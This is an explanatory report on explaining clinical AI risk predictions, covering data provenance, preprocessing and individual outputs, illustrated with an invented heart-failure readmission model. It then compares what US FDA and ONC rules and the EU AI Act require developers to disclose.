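# Explaining clinical AI predictions: adequate reasons for data preparation, data lineage and model output

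## What must be explained in a clinical prediction, and to whom

A clinical prediction model is software that uses facts from a patient's record to estimate, usually as a probability, whether the patient has a condition or will suffer some event. Hospitals use these models for tasks such as spotting inpatients who may get worse and choosing outpatients for closer follow-up. In 2024, about seven in ten American hospitals ran predictive software inside their electronic records. The clinician sees a number or a coloured flag, which is the output of a pipeline that runs from source records through data preparation and the model to the screen. People made choices at every stage of that pipeline.

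Anyone who has to act on a clinical prediction, or is accountable for it, will want reasons for some of the choices behind it. A rationale is a stated reason for a choice or an output, together with evidence a reader can use to check it. "We left out patients who died in hospital" only reports a choice. It becomes a rationale when the writer adds that patients who died cannot be readmitted and gives the number of records removed.

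### An invented example: readmission after heart failure

The hospital, model and figures in this example are invented. When the hospital discharges a patient treated for heart failure (a heart that pumps too weakly for the body's needs), it wants to know how likely the patient is to return within 30 days. Its data team builds a model from 12,000 past discharges. If the predicted risk is 30% or more, the hospital offers extra follow-up.

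A real model of this kind might use dozens of facts. The simplified version uses two: whether the patient had a recent earlier admission, and whether a blood test showed raised creatinine, a marker of poor kidney function.

| Recent earlier admission | Raised creatinine | Predicted risk of readmission |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 12% |
| Yes | No | 22% |
| No | Yes | 16% |
| Yes | Yes | 32% |

The patient in the example has both, scores 32% and so gets the offer. For comparison, Becker's Hospital Review's *22 hospitals with the lowest heart failure readmission rates* gives the actual national readmission rate for heart failure as 19.7% from July 2021 to June 2024.

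The 32% describes a group of patients with the same score. If the model is well calibrated, meaning its estimates agree with what later happens, about 32 of every 100 of these patients will return within 30 days. Alkan, Sivangi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interpret a 15% risk of death the same way. The score alone does not identify which patients will return.

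In the table, an earlier admission alone adds 10 percentage points to the reference risk of 12%, and raised creatinine alone adds 4. Adding both gives 26%, which is below the hospital's threshold. The model predicts 32%, so the other 6 points come from the combination, and without them this patient would not get the follow-up. Any explanation that credits each fact separately has to divide those 6 points among the facts somehow.

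Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argue that a model's output must connect to a defined user, a clinical decision and a resulting action. Here the user is the clinician arranging the discharge, who must decide whether this patient needs the extra follow-up.

### From the record to the screen

Three things need reasons along the way: where the data came from, how the hospital prepared them, and why this patient got this output.

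Data lineage, also known as provenance, is the record of where each piece of data came from and what happened to it afterwards. The creatinine result comes from a blood sample that a nurse draws and the laboratory measures, and it enters the record with a unit and a time. The earlier admission is an entry that ward staff or billing clerks made for their own purposes. Alkan and colleagues point out that hospitals often collected a model's data for some other purpose, so developers have to ask whether the records represent the patients the model will serve. Lineage can also affect the prediction for a single patient. If the earlier admission was at a different hospital, and this hospital's system holds only its own admissions, the model receives the raised creatinine without the admission and returns 16%. The patient gets no extra follow-up, and nothing on the screen shows that an admission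 is missing.

Preprocessing means everything the team does to the data before the model uses them, including selecting patients, defining the outcome, filling gaps, converting units and grouping codes. Even a model that uses only two facts requires many of these decisions, such as how many months back counts as "recent", what creatinine level counts as "raised", and which returns to hospital count as readmissions. The *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, run by the US Medicare agency (CMS), counts only unplanned readmissions within 30 days of discharge. A hospital that also counted planned returns would be predicting a different outcome under the same name.

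Some patients will have no creatinine result on file. The team can drop these patients, which loses information, or estimate the missing value from other facts in the record. Alkan and colleagues add that a missing test may be related to the outcome. If the laboratory was late with the result for the patient in the example, and the team silently treated it as normal, the prediction would be 22% instead of 32%.

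Finally, the model turns the two facts into a risk, and someone asks why. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts drew up guidance on this in 2024. *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* defines "logic" as information about how a device reached an output, and "explainability" as the degree to which a person can understand that logic.

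Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), categorises explanations a little differently in *What goes into an explanation?* Its "rationale explanation" gives the reasons for an outcome, while its "data explanation" covers both sources and preparation, including who chose the data and what they did about quality problems. Sources and preparation still deserve separate accounts, because either can be flawed when the other is sound. Careful preparation cannot make up for records in which half the admissions are missing, for example. The people who can explain each may well work in different departments.

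### The whole model and the single patient

An explanation can describe the whole model or a single prediction. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, uses the usual terms for these, global and local explainability. In the readmission model as a whole, an earlier admission raises the risk more than creatinine does. This does not help explain the prediction for a patient with raised creatinine and no earlier admission, because creatinine accounts for the entire rise in predicted risk from 12% to 16%.

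Explanations of the data can be divided in a similar way. The ICO separates process-based explanations, about how an organisation built and governs its system, from outcome-based ones, about a particular decision. A process-based explanation would cover the origin of the 12,000 discharges. The date of this patient's blood test belongs in an outcome-based explanation, and even a perfect document about the training data will not contain it.

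An interpretable model is one simple enough that its structure serves as the explanation, such as a points score or the four-row table above. A table like that for 20 yes-or-no facts would have more than a million rows. For a model that nobody can read directly, developers compute an explanation afterward, called a post hoc explanation. This is often a feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction.

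Hildt describes a study in which researchers trained three neural networks to sort brain scans by stage of dementia. Each network classified over 82% of the test scans correctly. A post hoc method then marked the brain regions that mattered to each network, and these regions only partly overlapped. Hildt finds this counterintuitive, since a doctor would expect the same regions to matter each time. The networks may have relied on different regions, or the method, which only approximates a network, may have misdescribed at least one of them. The accuracy figures do not show which explanation is correct. A doctor who reads the marked regions as findings about Alzheimer's disease is mistaken, because they are an account of one model.

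### Fidelity, readability and plausibility

Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation describes what the model or pipeline did. Readability is how easily the intended reader can understand and use the explanation in the time available. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems, whether or not it is true of the model.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives an early and clear statement of the difference between faithfulness and plausibility in research on language software. Jacovi and Goldberg credit the terms to earlier writers and complain that researchers kept conflating the two, often without saying which they had tested.

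The readmission model shows how the two come apart. Suppose the screen displays this sentence beside the 32%: "High risk, mainly because of poor kidney function." A cardiologist would probably nod. Kidney trouble and heart failure often go together, and this patient's creatinine really is raised. But take away the raised creatinine and the risk falls by 10 points, to 22%. Take away the earlier admission and it falls by 16, to 16%. The earlier admission also adds more when each fact stands alone. So the sentence is readable, plausible and false to the model. A clinician who believed it might adjust the patient's drugs to protect the kidneys and never ask what went wrong after the last discharge. (Even a faithful sentence would describe only a pattern in past discharges. Whether lowering the creatinine would keep this patient at home is a separate medical question.)

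Software can produce such sentences by design. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then writes one for each prediction. If nurses often write that a patient lives alone, the generator may learn to write it too, even when explaining a model that has no information about households.

They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the reader takes it for the model's reasoning and acts on it. Their example is a judge reading a prediction of reoffending. An obviously silly explanation makes the reader cautious.

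Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore cannot establish fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that someone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better decisions do not establish fidelity either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would perform better, though the highlights reveal nothing about how the system reached its answers. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tracked the gaze of 19 intensive care doctors and found a further weakness of ratings. The doctors' ratings of explanations were unrelated to how much they had looked at them.

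Most complex models cannot be explained with perfect fidelity, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They propose that researchers measure how faithful an explanation is, for a given model and task or even for a given region of inputs, and ask whether that is enough for the intended use. The four-row table avoids this problem because it is both complete and short. A readable explanation of a larger model has to leave out most of the model, and those omissions can make it inaccurate.

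### Four readers, four questions

Much of the research explains predictions to developers, whose questions differ from those of the people the predictions affect. In the 2026 review *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, every included study produced explanations for technical specialists.

| Reader | Main question | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside clinician | Should I act on this output for this patient? | Seconds |
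| Hospital review committee | Should we use this model on our patients? | About two months of staff work, then a monthly meeting (one US hospital system) |
| Regulator | Is the product safe and effective for its stated use, and do users learn its limits? | No published figure |
| Patient | Did software affect my care, is it right about me, and who is responsible? | No published figure |

Clinicians often spend only seconds on an alert. Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, timed 1.2 million pop-up alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics in 2015 and 2016. The median inpatient alert stayed open for 2.4 seconds, and clinicians closed 67% of them in under 3 seconds. Patient safety alerts stayed open for 5.2 seconds. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, a clinician could read some ten words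 in the median inpatient alert, or twenty in a safety warning. The time also fell as alerts became familiar, with a new blood pressure alert staying open for 10 seconds in its first two months and 6 from the third. These were pop-ups in one health system, and few resembled a risk score. A clinician planning a discharge may well spend longer on a score, but a paragraph of explanation is still a lot to ask them to read.

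The small space available should go to what *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) asks for: the evidence behind the output, its uncertainty, the relevant limits and its bearing on the immediate decision. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the software when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Clinicians may also have to defend an override in the record, and an opaque system can make that impossible, according to *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (2026). *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026) reports that doctors tend to look for a fit with the clinical context. Checking for that fit is reasonable, but it would not catch the false sentence about kidneys.

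Hildt recounts a trial in Copenhagen in which a model analysed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests without explaining its alerts. The model recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did, and faster, yet dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than those who did not. The lack of explanations may be part of the reason, as may poor training or the number of false alarms, but no study has investigated which it was. Dispatchers would need to be able to understand any explanation at a glance.

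A committee has time for questions that no clinician can settle at the bedside. Whether one patient returns is almost no evidence of whether 32% was the right figure, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) concludes that hospitals have to monitor calibration and fairness at the level of the whole system. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stanford's hospital system reviews models. Its team asks whether the developers used data that fairly represent the hospital's own patients, whether anyone has tested the model for safety in a similar setting, and whether its methods are open to audit. The team completes about one assessment a month with two under way at a time, so each probably takes about two months, and senior leaders read the first-stage reports at a monthly meeting. Smaller hospitals may have no comparable review process.

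One Stanford review shows why the committee needs an account of the data as well as the model. The proposed model would predict which cancer patients would make unplanned emergency visits. The developers had trained it on patients who came to the emergency department, so it might direct help towards people who readily seek care and away from those who stay at home. Explaining any single patient's score would not have revealed this problem.

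Regulators review information about a product more than about individual patients. In their principles, the FDA and its partners recommend describing the training and testing data, summarizing clinical studies, and disclosing known biases and any patient groups that the data represent poorly. They recommend explaining the model's logic only when it is available and easily understood. These principles describe good practice and are separate from the legal duties in the United States and Europe.

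The sources disagree about how much to explain to patients. *The pediatric AI readiness framework* (2026) holds that families do not usually need a technical account of the model's logic, which may confuse them. They need to know whether software contributed to the advice, what it is for, how uncertain it is, and that the clinician remains accountable and can overrule it. The ICO also wants people to have the reasons for a decision so that they can challenge it. These positions are closer in the readmission example, where the patient has no use for a formula but can check two facts. If the earlier admission on file belongs to someone else with the same name, the patient is the person most likely to notice, and correcting the record lowers the predicted risk from 32% to 16%.

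## What United States rules ask developers to explain

How much an American developer has to explain depends first on whether the software is legally a medical device. The FDA oversees medical devices and can require evidence before they go on sale. It does not review other software in advance, but software that advises clinicians stays outside the definition only as long as they can check the basis of its advice for themselves. Since January 2025, separate rules for hospital record software have also required a detailed label on predictive tools, but this requirement ends on 28 December 2026.

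### The four criteria

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed five categories of software from the definition of a medical device. One is clinical decision support, which helps a clinician decide about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, but this software is excluded only if it meets four criteria. FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. It was issued on 6 January and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January.

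1. The software does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works on medical information, such as laboratory results, diagnoses and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

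The criteria are law, but the FDA's interpretation of them is nonbinding guidance, so a company may meet them in another way. Software that advises patients or their families fails the third criterion, so an app that showed the readmission score to the patient would be a device even if the clinician's version were not.

### What the fourth criterion asks for

The FDA recommends that companies meet the fourth criterion by giving clinicians four kinds of information, in the software or in its labelling. The right-hand column applies them to the invented readmission model.

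| What the FDA recommends | What it would mean for the readmission model |
|---|---|
| The intended use, user and patients | For clinicians arranging the discharge of patients treated for heart failure |
| The inputs the software needs, how to obtain them, why they matter and what quality they must have | How many months back an admission counts as "recent", whether admissions elsewhere count, and the unit, timing and cut-off for creatinine |
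| A plain-language account of the method, the data and the validation | A statistical model built from 12,000 past discharges, who those patients were, and how well the model predicted for patients it had not seen |
| Relevant facts about this patient, known and unknown | Earlier admission on file; creatinine raised, with the date of the sample, or a warning that there is no result |

The third row is the most demanding. The description of the data should let clinicians judge whether the patients whose data were used to build the model resemble their own, for instance in sex, ethnicity, disease and place of treatment. It should also show whether the developers followed good practice, such as testing the model on different data from those used to build it. The description of the validation should identify patient groups in which the software is untested or its performance varies a lot. The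 FDA recommends giving this background in plain language, however complex the software is and whether or not its methods are proprietary.

The fourth row would help the patient whose creatinine result reached the record late, because a clinician who sees a warning can call the laboratory. Such a warning cannot flag an earlier admission at another hospital, so the clinician has to rely on a general note in the input requirements that the model has data only on admissions to this hospital.

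Together, the four rows touch on where the data came from, how they were prepared and the individual output, but they call for descriptions more than reasons. A company could state that it excluded patients who died in hospital without saying why or how many there were.

In two of the FDA's examples, the agency would treat software as a device solely because it discloses too little. In the first, software reads a patient's record, including the latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options. The company trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and clearly states its purpose, intended users and patients, and the decision is not urgent. But the clinician cannot tell which facts from the record the software considers, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. In the second, software ranks treatments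 for depression by the results of published studies, but does not supply the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient.

By that standard, a clinician would learn very little from "trained on 12,000 discharges." The mammography example also implies that a company should name the variables that mattered most. The FDA's recommendations don't include a test of whether the named variables are the right ones. The false sentence about poor kidney function could therefore pass a clinician's review, because it names a real input.

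### Urgent decisions and crowded screens

In the FDA's view, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet the fourth criterion, however much it discloses, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The agency is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. A clinician may follow bad advice, or fail to act because no prompt appeared, and both errors become more likely under time pressure. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device.

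FDA staff gave more detail on the device definition at an online meeting for companies on 11 March 2026. According to the transcript, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an alert can fall outside the definition if the clinician has time to consider the recommendation behind it. Use in acute care or with hospital patients does not by itself decide whether an alert is a device. Software that uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, may also fall outside the definition if it actually enables the clinician to review the basis for its recommendations.

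The FDA considers how much time a decision allows, which may be far more than the clinician takes. A doctor planning a discharge has hours in principle, but the median inpatient alert at Duke stayed open for 2.4 seconds. In its examples of software that passes, the agency writes that the clinician "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines or studies involved. Usability testing could check this assumption about the user, and the agency notes in its guidance that some developers may need to do such testing. When asked in March what kind of test would count, the FDA had no specific recommendations, but said it might request such evidence if it doubted that a product met the criterion.

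Because a full account can be too long to use, the FDA recommends presenting information in a way that "avoids information overload", with the facts most relevant to the decision first and further detail available. For the readmission model, the first view might show the score, the two facts behind it and any warning about missing data, with a link to the history of the 12,000 discharges. This is a reasonable way to make the account both complete and readable, provided that the short version is accurate by itself and some users read the long one.

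### One recommendation instead of several

The third criterion is hard for risk scores to meet. The FDA reads "recommendations" to mean options that a clinician weighs up, such as a ranked or unranked list of treatments, so a program that gives a single specific answer does not meet the criterion. Under a strict reading, nearly every program that gives a single number for a patient would be a device.

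In January 2026 the FDA announced that it would not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. Under this policy, known as enforcement discretion, the software is still legally a device, and the FDA could withdraw the policy without a change in the statute because it rests on guidance. A company that relies on the policy must still meet the fourth criterion, so it must give clinicians the same explanation as before.

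For example, the FDA would use its discretion not to regulate a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood marker of heart strain. It would regulate the same program if the program predicted an event in the next 24 hours or also used genetic variants with no established relevance. The same discretion covers estimates of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, but not a prediction of death during the operation based on near real-time measurements.

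### Is the readmission model a device?

If a company sold the readmission model to hospitals, the first criterion would seem easy to meet, because a single laboratory result counts as medical information and an earlier admission is an ordinary entry in the record. The boundary between medical information and a pattern would matter more if the model followed creatinine over several days. The FDA treats a series of readings of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, over 24 hours as a pattern, which makes the software a device. Yet its examples of non-device software include a program that interprets a hospital patient's daily metabolic panel, a set of blood tests that normally includes creatinine.

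On the second criterion, doctors already accept that both facts are relevant to heart failure. A real model with dozens of inputs would be more likely to fall short, because the FDA wants "well-understood and accepted sources" to support the relevance of each input, and machine learning often uses facts that predict the outcome for no established medical reason.

The model fails the third criterion because it gives a single score, but FDA staff said in March that a single risk score qualifies for enforcement discretion if giving one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The wording on the screen could matter, because "Risk 32%; consider extra follow-up" leaves the judgement to the clinician more clearly than "Arrange follow-up" does.

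The answer becomes uncertain at the fourth criterion. One of the FDA's examples of a device is software for managing heart failure patients that analyses information such as daily heart rate, oxygen level and blood pressure "to predict heart failure hospitalization". The agency says this software gives a specific output and supports time-critical decisions. The readmission model predicts much the same event in a similar group of patients.

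The two differ in their data and their timing. The heart failure software's use of daily readings suggests that it detects when a patient is getting worse now, so that someone can step in within hours or days. The readmission model runs once, at discharge, predicts 30 days ahead and leads to a follow-up appointment. In that respect it is closer to the program that predicts future cardiovascular events. But the FDA does not state how far ahead the heart failure software predicts, and it gives no example of a 30-day readmission score. Enforcement discretion seems the more likely outcome for a version of the readmission model that discloses what the fourth criterion requires. The FDA would probably intend to regulate a version that hid its inputs as a device. Companies can ask the agency about their own product through a formal request for a device determination or an earlier, less formal submission.

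### What the FDA asks of software that is a device

A company whose model is a medical device has to justify it to the FDA as well as to clinicians. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on what to put in an application. The agency asks companies to explain how they collected, cleaned and labelled their data, how they kept test data separate from development data, and how well both represent the intended patients. It also asks for a description of the model, its performance in different groups of patients, and the company's plans for monitoring it after sale. For users and the public, the agency suggests a model card, a short structured document that describes a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. The draft is not settled policy, and a final version may have replaced it.

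This comes closer to a full account of data lineage and preprocessing than the fourth criterion does, but most of it goes to the regulator in confidence. The 2024 transparency principles from the FDA and its partners cover the information users receive. They also advise companies to provide information at the point in people's work where they need it, and to tell users when a product changes.

When the FDA clears a device, it usually publishes a summary of the evidence, but these summaries often omit basic information. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, examined the summaries for 691 devices cleared between September 1995 and July 2023. About 47% did not report the study design, 53% did not give the size of the training sample, and 95.5% had no demographic information about patients. The FDA's reviewers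 may have seen the missing information, and a company may disclose more in its labelling. But a hospital committee that read only the public summary would rarely learn whether the device had been tested on patients like its own.

### The 31 source attributes

Another agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) in the Department of Health and Human Services, runs a certification programme for hospital record software. Developers join voluntarily, but hospitals need certified software to take part in Medicare's programmes for sharing records. In 2021, about 96% of hospitals had certified software.

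In January 2024 ONC issued the Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability rule (HTI-1). It covered any tool that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) notes that this definition did not depend on the tool's risk or intended use. The rule therefore covered a readmission score whether or not the FDA considered the score a device.

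Developers had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users for each such tool. The deadline was 31 December 2024, according to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a professional society for health information technology. Users had to be able to reach a plain-language description directly on the screen, by drilling down or through a link. The label went further than the FDA's fourth criterion in some respects and less far in others.

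| Information | FDA's fourth criterion | ONC's source attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and patients | Yes | Yes |
| Training data and validation | Yes | Yes |
| Who developed the tool and who paid for it | Not listed | Yes |
| Uses for which the tool is unsuitable | Not listed separately | Yes |
| Use of demographic and social data | Only as part of the inputs | Yes, as separate items |
| Plans for maintenance and monitoring | Not listed | Yes |
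| Missing or unexpected values for this patient | Yes | No, the label describes the tool |

The label described only the tool, so readers could learn from it that a readmission model was built on one hospital's discharges, but not why this patient scored 32%.

The duty applied to developers of certified software. ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that the duty covered any predictive tool they supplied as part of a certified product, including tools that others had developed. A model built by a hospital's own data team, like the one in the invented example, had no such label unless the team wrote one.

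### Why ONC removed them

ONC proposed to drop the requirement on 29 December 2025, just under a year after the deadline for developers to comply. The proposal was part of a larger deregulation, in which ONC wanted to eliminate 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The final rule, HTI-5, appeared on 28 October 2026. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) reports that ONC removed 14 criteria, revised seven and kept 39 intact. ONC removed 20 fewer criteria than it had proposed, but it still dropped the source attribute requirement. It also ended a related duty on developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

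ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), justifies the whole package as a way to remove "burdensome and unnecessary requirements", leave developers more time for their customers' needs and increase competition. On the labels specifically, Nonalgorithmic's essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that ONC found clinicians rarely opened them during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. ONC also held that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* adds two reasons from the proposal: nobody had shown that the labels were clinically useful, and removing them fitted the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

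ONC estimates the savings at $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year. That figure covers the entire rule, so it does not show what the labels cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents companies that sell electronic health record software, welcomed the rule in general terms while still studying the text.

Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments on the labels opposed removing them. Some commenters argued that ONC had considered the wrong readers, because the labels were used by the hospital staff who buy software, govern its use and look after safety. ONC acknowledged that transparency had value but went ahead with the removal.

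The commenters' objection is strong. Clinicians understandably did not read 31 items during a shift, but that does not show whether committees, which have weeks to review a model, read them. A hospital could use the label before buying a tool, and later to compare the developer's claims with the tool's performance. The lack of demonstrated benefit after less than a year is also weak evidence against the labels. Still, the objection does not prove that many committees read the labels, and a smaller hospital without a review committee may have had nobody to read them.

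If clinicians rarely open background information, as ONC's finding suggests, placing the detail behind a link may satisfy the FDA's guidance on the fourth criterion without leading to much independent review. The short account on the first screen therefore has to provide most of the explanation.

### The duties that remain

The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for three instructions that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by GAO, the federal audit office. From 28 December, a developer can keep its certification without supplying the source attributes, so hospitals that want them will have to ask for them in their contracts.

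HTI-5 leaves in place the rules against information blocking, which prohibit developers and hospitals from obstructing the lawful exchange of health records. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that ONC has delayed its decisions on changing these rules. The rules affect explanations indirectly, because a readmission model can account for an admission at another hospital only if it receives that hospital's record.

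A company that keeps its product outside the FDA's device review as decision support must still enable clinicians to review the basis for its recommendations. The company itself decides whether it meets this requirement, and no official checks the explanation before clinicians start using the product. Nonalgorithmic slightly understates the remaining protection when it concludes that the nondiscrimination rule is now the only federal minimum for the many tools outside device review.

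The nondiscrimination rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act binds hospitals and other health providers that receive federal money. They must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through the tools they use to support decisions about patients. Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify which tools use inputs that measure any of these characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. The rule covers tools that hospitals build themselves, as well as paper scores and flowcharts.

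The rule does not require the developer to explain anything. A hospital could previously learn from the source attributes whether a tool used demographic data, which is the first thing it needs to know to comply. Now it must get that information from the developer or work it out itself.

The two-input readmission model uses none of the listed characteristics, so the duty to examine particular inputs would not apply to it unless an input such as the patient's age were added. The general ban applies either way. Suppose patients from one ethnic group more often have their earlier admissions at hospitals whose records are not available to the model. The model would underestimate their risk, and the hospital would offer them less follow-up, even though ethnicity is not an input. A list of inputs would not reveal the problem. To find it, the hospital would have to know where the admission data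 came from and compare predicted with actual readmissions in each group.

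## What European rules ask developers to explain

European law has no exemption like the American one for software whose advice clinicians can check. Software that predicts the course of a patient's disease is usually a medical device in Europe, however much its developer discloses. From August 2028, developers of most such software that learns from data will also have to meet the documentation duties of the EU's AI Act, unless a pending revision of device law removes them. Patients can seek an explanation under data protection law, though their claim is weakest when a doctor has reviewed the prediction.

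### When medical software counts as high-risk

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Under Article 6(1), software that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess the device before it goes on sale. Notified bodies are outside organisations that national authorities have approved to check products. Software is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes a few health uses such as emergency triage.

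Under the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, software intended for the "prediction" or "prognosis" of disease counts as a medical device. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes, and must be assessed by a notified body. If a company sold a full version of the readmission model to hospitals, it would probably be class IIa and so high-risk. The company might object that a return to hospital is an administrative event and a follow-up appointment is not treatment, but this would be hard to sustain if it presented the score in its own brochure as a guide to the patient's care.

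The position changes if the hospital's own data team builds the model, as in the invented example. Device law lets a hospital make devices for its own patients without assessment by a notified body, on certain conditions. Since high-risk status under Article 6(1) depends on an outside assessment, a model built in-house appears not to be high-risk unless its use is listed in Annex III. The hospital could then run the same model as a neighbouring hospital with far less documentation.

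*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the AI Act, also narrows the meaning of "safety component". An AI feature inside a device no longer qualifies if it only adds convenience or efficiency and its failure would not endanger anyone. This exclusion does not help the seller of a readmission score, because the score is the whole product.

### What the developer must document, and for whom

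The Act calls the developer a "provider" and the hospital that uses the software a "deployer". The developer has most of the duties, but the documents it must produce go to different readers.

| Part of the Act | What the developer must do | Who sees the result | Example from the readmission model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Manage the origin, preparation and quality of the data | Notified body and authorities, through the technical file | Which hospitals' admissions are missing from the 12,000 discharges |
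| Article 11 and Annex IV | Write a technical file before sale and keep it current | Notified body and authorities | Why the team left out patients who died in hospital |
| Article 12 | Build in automatic logs | Developer, hospital and, on request, authorities | When the model ran and what it returned |
| Article 13 | Supply instructions that let users interpret the output | Hospital and its clinicians | How the model treats a missing creatinine result |
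| Article 14 | Design the software so that people can oversee it | The clinician who uses the score | A way to set the score aside |

Article 10 covers both lineage and preprocessing. The developer must keep track of how the data were collected, where they came from and, for personal data, why they were originally collected. The original purpose matters for the readmission model's data on earlier admissions, which billing clerks may have entered for payment. The developer must also manage labelling, cleaning and similar steps, and state its assumptions about what the data measure. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

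Developers must also look for gaps in the data and for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination. This search should reveal, for example, whether patients from one ethnic group more often had their earlier admissions elsewhere. To measure this, the developer would need to know patients' ethnicity, which data protection law restricts. The amending regulation permits developers to use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data would not be enough and they delete the data afterwards. Hospitals may now use the same permission for their own checks.

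Annex IV requires developers to document these practices. The Act comes close to requiring a rationale in the full sense, because the file must cover the main design choices "including the rationale and assumptions made". Developers must also describe what the model optimises, how they obtained, selected and cleaned the data, and how accurate the model is for particular groups. The file must include signed and dated test reports. The FDA's fourth criterion allows a developer to report an exclusion without defending it, but under Annex IV that would leave the file visibly incomplete.

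Hospitals, however, have no general right to read the Annex IV technical file. A review committee receives the instructions for use, which need to include details of the training data only "when appropriate". Small and medium-sized developers may also provide the Annex IV information in a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. Small companies make much medical software, so the quality of that form will matter a good deal.

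Under the Act, the software must record events that help people to identify risks and monitor its operation, but for medical software the Act does not list the data a log must contain. A log entry might give only the time and the result, 22%, and no one could tell from it whether the model had received the creatinine value or had treated a missing result as normal. Developers and hospitals must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Six months is long enough to see whether a patient returned within 30 days, but perhaps too short for a complaint made a year later.

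Article 13 requires instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". This is easy for the four-row table, but complete instructions for a model with dozens of inputs are hard to keep concise, and the Act has no rule for choosing between completeness and concision. The instructions must cover the software's intended purpose, its accuracy, and the known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create a risk to health. They must describe the software's ability to explain its own output only "where applicable", so the Act does not clearly oblige a developer to give reasons for every score.

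A wrong explanation, such as the sentence that attributed the 32% mainly to poor kidney function, would make it harder for the clinician to interpret the score correctly. Correct interpretation is an express aim of Article 14, so a regulator would have firmer grounds to object than under the FDA's fourth criterion. But the Act does not prescribe a test of fidelity, and the technical standards that could supply one are late.

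Article 14 also obliges the developer to help clinicians understand the software's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. The hospital must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The article sets no minimum review time, so clinicians may have all these options but not use them if they close the score within seconds.

### The right to an explanation, and whom it leaves out

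Article 86 is the only part of the Act that gives the person affected by a decision a right to an explanation. They can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It also covers decisions made by a human, as long as the system's output was a basis for them.

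The right covers only systems in Annex III, and most clinical software is high-risk under the product rule instead.

| Medical use | Does Article 86 reach it? |
|---|---|
| Sorting emergency calls or triaging emergency patients | Yes |
| Assessing, for a public authority, who is eligible for essential healthcare services | Yes |
| Assessing risk and setting prices for health or life insurance | Yes |
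| Diagnosing a patient or predicting a complication | No, unless the use also falls in Annex III |

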